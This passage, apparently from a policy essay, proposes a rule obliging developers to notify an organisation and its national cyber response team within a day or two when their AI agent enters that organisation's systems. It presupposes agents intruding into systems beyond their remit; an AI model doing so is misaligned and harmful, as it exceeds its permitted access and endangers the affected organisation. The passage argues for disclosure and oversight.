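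A simpler rule would have helped more. Legislators could require a developer whose agent enters an organisation's systems to tell that organisation and its country's cyber response team within a day or two of finding out. Governments would not have to reveal intelligence, and companies would not have to share secrets with rivals, because the recipient already owns the affected system. Governments could make reporting easier by publishing a staffed contact address, so that the next warning doesn't arrive in a general inbox.
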